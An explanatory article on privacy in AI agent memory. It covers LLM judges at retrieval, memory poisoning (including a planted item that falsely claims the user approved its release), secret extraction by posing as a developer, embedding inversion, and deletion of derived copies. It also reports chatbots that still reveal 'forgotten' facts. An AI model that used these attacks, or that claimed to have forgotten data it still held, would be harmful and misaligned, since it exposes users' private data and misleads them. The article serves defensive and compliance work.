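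It isn't clear how far this result would apply to other stores. Even without the policy, MilaMem supplied fewer permitted details than HippoRAG 2, so on a system that retrieves nearly everything, the policy might withhold more permitted details or prevent more improper disclosures. The researchers scored the results with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and didn't check its scores against human judgement.

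A check at retrieval can also stop poisoned memories. A policy designed for that purpose raised the share of attacks that failed to influence MilaMem's answers from 40% to 82%. The share was 85% when items were screened at storage and 89% with both checks. The two checks partly made up for each other's mistakes, which is a reason not to replace scanning with judging at use.

### What the judge gets wrong

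Like a scanner, a judge that considers items one by one can miss information that is sensitive only in combination. The HEAMS policy decides on each entry separately, so it could pass the appointment date, the programme code and the directory entry, which together reveal the counselling. To catch this, the judge would have to read the retrieved items together or check the finished message. Even a check on each message could miss the secret if the agent sent the date in one email and the code in another.

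Language models also make obvious errors when they judge. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of human annotators. In one case, the model flagged a reply for using Thomas Davis's information from memory, although the reply never mentioned Davis. In another, two replies made the same unauthorised promises and the model flagged only one. The model was grading finished replies, not guarding a memory store, but a guard that made the same errors would block a harmless reply and let a harmful one through.

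Some of these errors come from how the question is asked. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) criticise research on language models for using contextual integrity without following its basic principles, and for overlooking models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt and the position of items within it. A judge with this weakness might release a diagnosis listed third but withhold the same diagnosis listed first.

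Other errors come from missing facts. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that people rely on knowledge beyond the text of a conversation when they decide what is appropriate, so an observer who has only the text can't make the same decision. If Cam says "Tell Dana why I can't come on Thursday", the judge needs to know whether Dana is Cam's doctor, manager or sister, and can't tell from the name.

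Like a language model used for scanning, the judge has to read the data, so if an outside company hosts the judge, that company receives even the items the judge withholds. A poisoned item could contain text meant to mislead the judge, such as a false claim that the user has approved the item's release. Withheld items also remain in the store, so someone who copies the disk gets them without going through the judge.

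Each retrieval also takes longer. If an agent made 20 tool calls for a single request, with one check before each, the checks would add 92 seconds at GPT-5.2's speed in the MemPrivacy test, or 41 seconds at the speed of MemPrivacy-4B, the small specialised model. Both figures assume that the judge checks everything retrieved at a step in one call. Checking ten items separately would multiply the computation, though running the checks in parallel would limit the delay.

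### A judge behind fixed rules

The best reply to these objections is to let the judge narrow what fixed access rules allow, but never widen it. If P is the set of items that the rules permit and J is the set that the judge approves, the agent receives only the items in both:

released = P ∩ J

If the judge mistakenly approves everything, the agent receives P, as it would without a judge. If the judge rejects everything, the agent becomes less useful but reveals nothing from memory. Even if a poisoned item causes the judge to approve it, the item still can't reach a reader whom the rules exclude.

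The rules must not depend on the judge or on the text it reads. The audience rule meets this condition because it uses only the records of who was present. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) tests another gate that meets it. This gate starts from the authenticated identity of the person asking, follows recorded relationships to other people, and admits only what those people said. It doesn't use the text of the question or the memories, so no wording can influence it. But following every chain of relationships could admit too much. If the records link Cam to a doctor and the doctor to other patients, the gate could give Cam access to what those patients said.

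The judge then handles what fixed rules can't express. If Alice mentioned an illness in the group chat, the judge could keep it out of a discussion of promotions but allow it when the group is planning who will cover her shifts. A mistake would be embarrassing, but only people who had already heard about the illness would see it mentioned.

Applying the rules first also means that the judge never reads the items they exclude, so it processes less text and sees less private data. An operator could reduce the judge's work further, and save time on routine tasks, by calling it only when a message or tool call is about to leave the organisation, or when a retrieved item concerns a subject such as health or money. However, a filter by subject would again miss secrets that emerge only when items are combined.

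Passwords and keys need less judgement, because an agent rarely has a good reason to put one in a message. HEAMS supports a hybrid policy in which a language model reviews the matches that fixed rules find and also judges items that no rule matches. For secrets, it seems safer to accept every rule match without review and use the model only on items that no rule matches, where it might detect a password that has no standard form.

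In doubtful cases, the system could ask the user. Cam knows who Dana is and can answer in a second, though Cam would soon stop reading the questions if they came with every message. Goel and colleagues say a memory system should ask for approval before recall whenever the user's policy requires it, but their benchmark doesn't yet test this.

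## Can detected data be removed from memory?

Scanning an existing memory store for sensitive data is useful only if the operator can then remove what the scan finds, including any copies the system has made.

### Following one phone number

Suppose Cam tells the trip planner, "My new number is 555-0142, in case the hotel needs to call." The number could end up in six places.

| Copy | What it may hold | What deletion must reach |
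|---|---|---|
| Original message | Cam's exact words | The message, any replies that repeat the number, and the old text left in the database file |
| Summary | "Cam gave the hotel a new number, 555-0142" | Every summary based on the message, and later summaries based on those |
| Extracted fact | "Cam's phone number is 555-0142" | The fact and any earlier versions in a history table |
| Embedding | A vector computed from any of these texts | The vector in the index file, as well as its entry in search results |
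| Log | Text sent to the model, and tool calls that contain the number | The agent's own logs and those of outside services, such as the hotel's |
| Backup | All of the above, as of last night | The backup files, or the key that decrypts them |

Deleted data can remain in the database file because many databases mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found such leftovers in Mem0's open-source software. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, from which it wrote 11 memories. They then searched for the secrets' topics and deleted the three memories that matched. No live memory mentioned a secret any more, but all three secrets were still in the vector store's file on disk. Mem0's history database also keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

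A scanner that used Mem0's search would have reported this store as clean, so a scan after deletion has to read the raw files. Ding and colleagues call a forget request that misses derived copies "only a retrieval edit" because it changes what a search returns without changing what the system stores.

### Deleting the summaries too

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, researchers at Workday, a business software company, measured how much a summary can preserve. They planted three random strings, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory. They then tried to extract the strings by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a debugging report.

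The agents revealed 73% of the strings with Google's Gemma 3 12B and 70% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini when memory held the users' own words. These rates fell to 29% and 28% when memory held only key facts, while the agents' recall of useful information about the user fell by only about five percentage points.

The reduction would probably be smaller for most personal data. A summariser can easily drop a meaningless string but is likely to keep a diagnosis, because that looks like a key fact about the user. The researchers also found that facts that can be paraphrased survived summarising better than exact strings.

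The deletion test used 50 of the histories. The table shows how many strings an attacker could still recover when the system stored key facts.

| Method | What happens to the summaries | Gemma | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Delete from the originals only | Nothing | 21% | 22% |
| Delete from the originals, then summarise again | The model rewrites them from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
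| Delete everywhere | The software removes the string and drops empty items | 0% | 0% |
| Redact everywhere | The software puts "[REDACTED]" in place of the string | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the originals left the copies in summaries intact. The other three methods all worked, but using random strings hid differences between them. Deleting or redacting a value everywhere requires the software to recognise it in every summary, even where the model has reworded it. Summarising again avoids this problem because the deleted sentence is no longer in the model's input, but it requires a model call for each affected session and works only if the system has kept the original conversation.

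The zeros come from only 50 histories, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The researchers also didn't check whether anything remained in embeddings or caches.

### Tracking what came from what

To rewrite the right summaries, a system has to identify which ones drew on the deleted message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a chatbot to forget that they live in Paris. After the two messages that state this are deleted, someone could still work out the location from later replies.

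Ohrimenko's solution is to record which messages the model had in its context each time it wrote something. When the user deletes a message, the software also deletes everything the model wrote with that message in its context, then everything it wrote with those texts in its context, and so on. This can remove a lot of harmless material. To limit the loss, the system gives the model only relevant past messages instead of always including the latest ones.

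Ameur and colleagues apply the same rule through encryption. Their system, Linera, gives every memory item its own key and computes a summary's key from the keys of the texts the model read while writing it. When a user deletes a message, the software makes that message's key impossible to compute, and with it the key of every summary that drew on the message. Those summaries become unreadable everywhere, including in old backups, without the software having to find them.

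The researchers tested this on ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, using a small open model to write the memories. They assumed an attacker had obtained every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of the secrets. Encrypting each item under its own unrelated key still left 67 exposed, mostly because the model had copied them into summaries and facts. With linked keys, the attacker recovered none.

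The drawback is the amount of memory lost. If a summary draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is about:

(1 − p)ᶠ

When users delete 1% of messages, a summary based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived items when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

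The system can write replacement memories from the messages that remain. With whole-session summaries, deleting 1% of messages lowered the agent's question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and writing new summaries brought it back to 27.9. Extracting facts from four messages at a time scored higher even before any deletion, at 31.8, so developers who expect deletion requests have good reason to choose it.

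This kind of deletion also makes a scanner's false alarms more harmful. The scanner in the earlier example flagged 1.4% of a store, and most of its alerts were wrong. If the flagged items were all original messages and the software deleted them automatically, it could also erase most of the session summaries. A person or a second detector should therefore confirm an alert before the software deletes the flagged item and everything linked to it.

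Linked keys can't remove information that left the system before the deletion, such as the number Cam's agent gave the hotel. They also don't help if Cam repeated the number in another message that nobody deleted.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An operator who deletes a memory item's text but keeps its embedding may leave the text recoverable. In 2023, researchers reconstructed text from embeddings with a method called vec2text. One model generates an initial guess at the text from its embedding. The software embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding, and uses a second model to correct the guess, repeating this until the two embeddings are close. At its best, the method exactly recovered 92% of passages that were 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words.

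Elaasar and Lopes applied the method to newer commercial embeddings in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of many extracted facts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. With Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

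These rates are lower than the 2023 result, but the texts and settings differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the method recovers numbers. Cam's phone number might be harder to reconstruct than a sentence about Cam's health, because one wrong digit makes it useless.

Deleting the embedding through the database's interface may not remove it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular vector database. Searches no longer returned the records, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index file. In a separate test on deleted vectors from 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, which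 they attribute to the notes being unlike the text the method usually handles.

The researchers' remedy is to encrypt the vectors and discard the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero. But the system must actually destroy the key. A key deleted in the usual way from an ordinary SQLite database may survive in the file's free space, like Mem0's deleted memories.

Adding random noise to embeddings is a weaker option for a store that has to stay searchable. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that search works well only when the amount of noise is very small. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that attempts to recover text failed against a different design, in which embeddings combined several tokens and included noise. Unless a store uses a tested protection, its operator should treat each embedding as another copy of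 the text.

### Replacing a key

Secrets are easier to deal with than personal data because their owner can make the copies useless. If a password or API key turns up in memory, the owner can revoke it at the provider and create a new one. The old value may remain in summaries, embeddings and backups, but it no longer gives access.

In April 2026, an AI company described finding two Google API keys and a Telegram bot token in the public history of a code repository. An AI assistant had written them into a daily snapshot and a session archive during routine note-keeping, and somebody had published the folder containing those notes with the rest of the project. The secrets had been public for weeks when GitHub's secret scanning detected them. The company had already replaced the keys, so it only had to remove them from the repository's history.

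If the keys had still worked, the company would have needed to revoke them before cleaning up the copies. Either redacting secrets before the assistant saved its notes or keeping the memory folder out of the repository would have prevented the leak.

A diagnosis can't be revoked like an API key. A person can change their phone number, with some inconvenience, but a diabetes diagnosis will be just as sensitive in ten years. If someone has already read it, deletion can only stop others from reading it too. Operators should therefore put most of their deletion effort into personal data, because a copy in a forgotten backup can still do harm years later.

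### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. There are exceptions, such as when another law requires the organisation to keep it. The article doesn't mention agents or embeddings, but regulators have begun to explain how such rights apply to them.

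Spain's regulator, the AEPD, says in its February 2026 guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's memory and logs must be designed so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them, including access, correction and erasure. Companies would therefore need to build in deletion before the first request arrives. The AEPD also wants memory to hold no more than the agent needs, which leaves less to delete.

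*Data protection and privacy risks*, a January 2026 report from the ICO, the British regulator, confirms that the UK GDPR's right to erasure applies to agents. It warns that complex data flows could make it harder to identify what a system holds about one person. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out that the report is not formal guidance.

Identifying a person's data is especially hard when that person isn't the agent's user. If Maria Lopez asks a company to erase her data, the note about her hosting account may be under the user_id of a colleague whose agent wrote it. Deleting everything under Maria's own identifier would miss that note. The company has to search every agent's memory for mentions of her, so a scanner that finds only half of all names could keep it from complying fully.

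Companies can't easily argue that erasure is impossible. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain that saved memories, unlike facts absorbed into a trained model, typically sit in storage that a company can search much like a customer database. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. An agent's guess that a user has diabetes may therefore be subject to the same duties as the user's own statement.

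### What "forget" controls do

Ohrimenko compared the deletion controls of three chatbots in a paper published in September 2026.

| Product | What users can delete | What remained in Ohrimenko's example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole conversations and remembered details | The fact came up again after the user asked ChatGPT to forget it |
| Copilot | Whole conversations and individual saved memories | The fact stayed in the chat, and Copilot referred to it later |
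| Gemini | Whole conversations and individual prompts | Gemini's own replies still revealed what the deleted prompt had said |

Each result comes from an example conversation, so the results don't show how often the controls fail, and the companies may have changed the controls since. Gemini offers the finest control over chat history, but deleting a single prompt leaves the replies that drew on it. Deleting the whole conversation is more thorough, but the user loses everything else in it. OpenAI says users may need to delete the chat in which they shared the information.

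Organisations have stronger tools for removing data. Microsoft applies the same retention rules and data-request procedures to Copilot's memory as to mailboxes, so administrators can search for a person's data and remove it.

Telling an agent to forget something is much less reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests in invented conversations. A system passed only if it had stored the information, stopped revealing it even under trick questions, and kept unrelated memories intact. The best result was two requests out of 135 (1.5%), and most systems passed none.

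Most of the requests left the stored data unchanged. The simplest system had no way to delete anything and saved the request as another memory. If Cam said "forget that my number is 555-0142", that system would store the number again. Other systems deleted too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, correctly answered only 20% of questions about facts nobody had asked it to forget.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by having ordinary code do the deletion. The agent would identify the items the user wants to delete, show them to the user for confirmation, and then call a function that deletes the originals, summaries and embeddings. The user could then check whether the agent had found the right items, instead of relying on its assurance that it had forgotten them.
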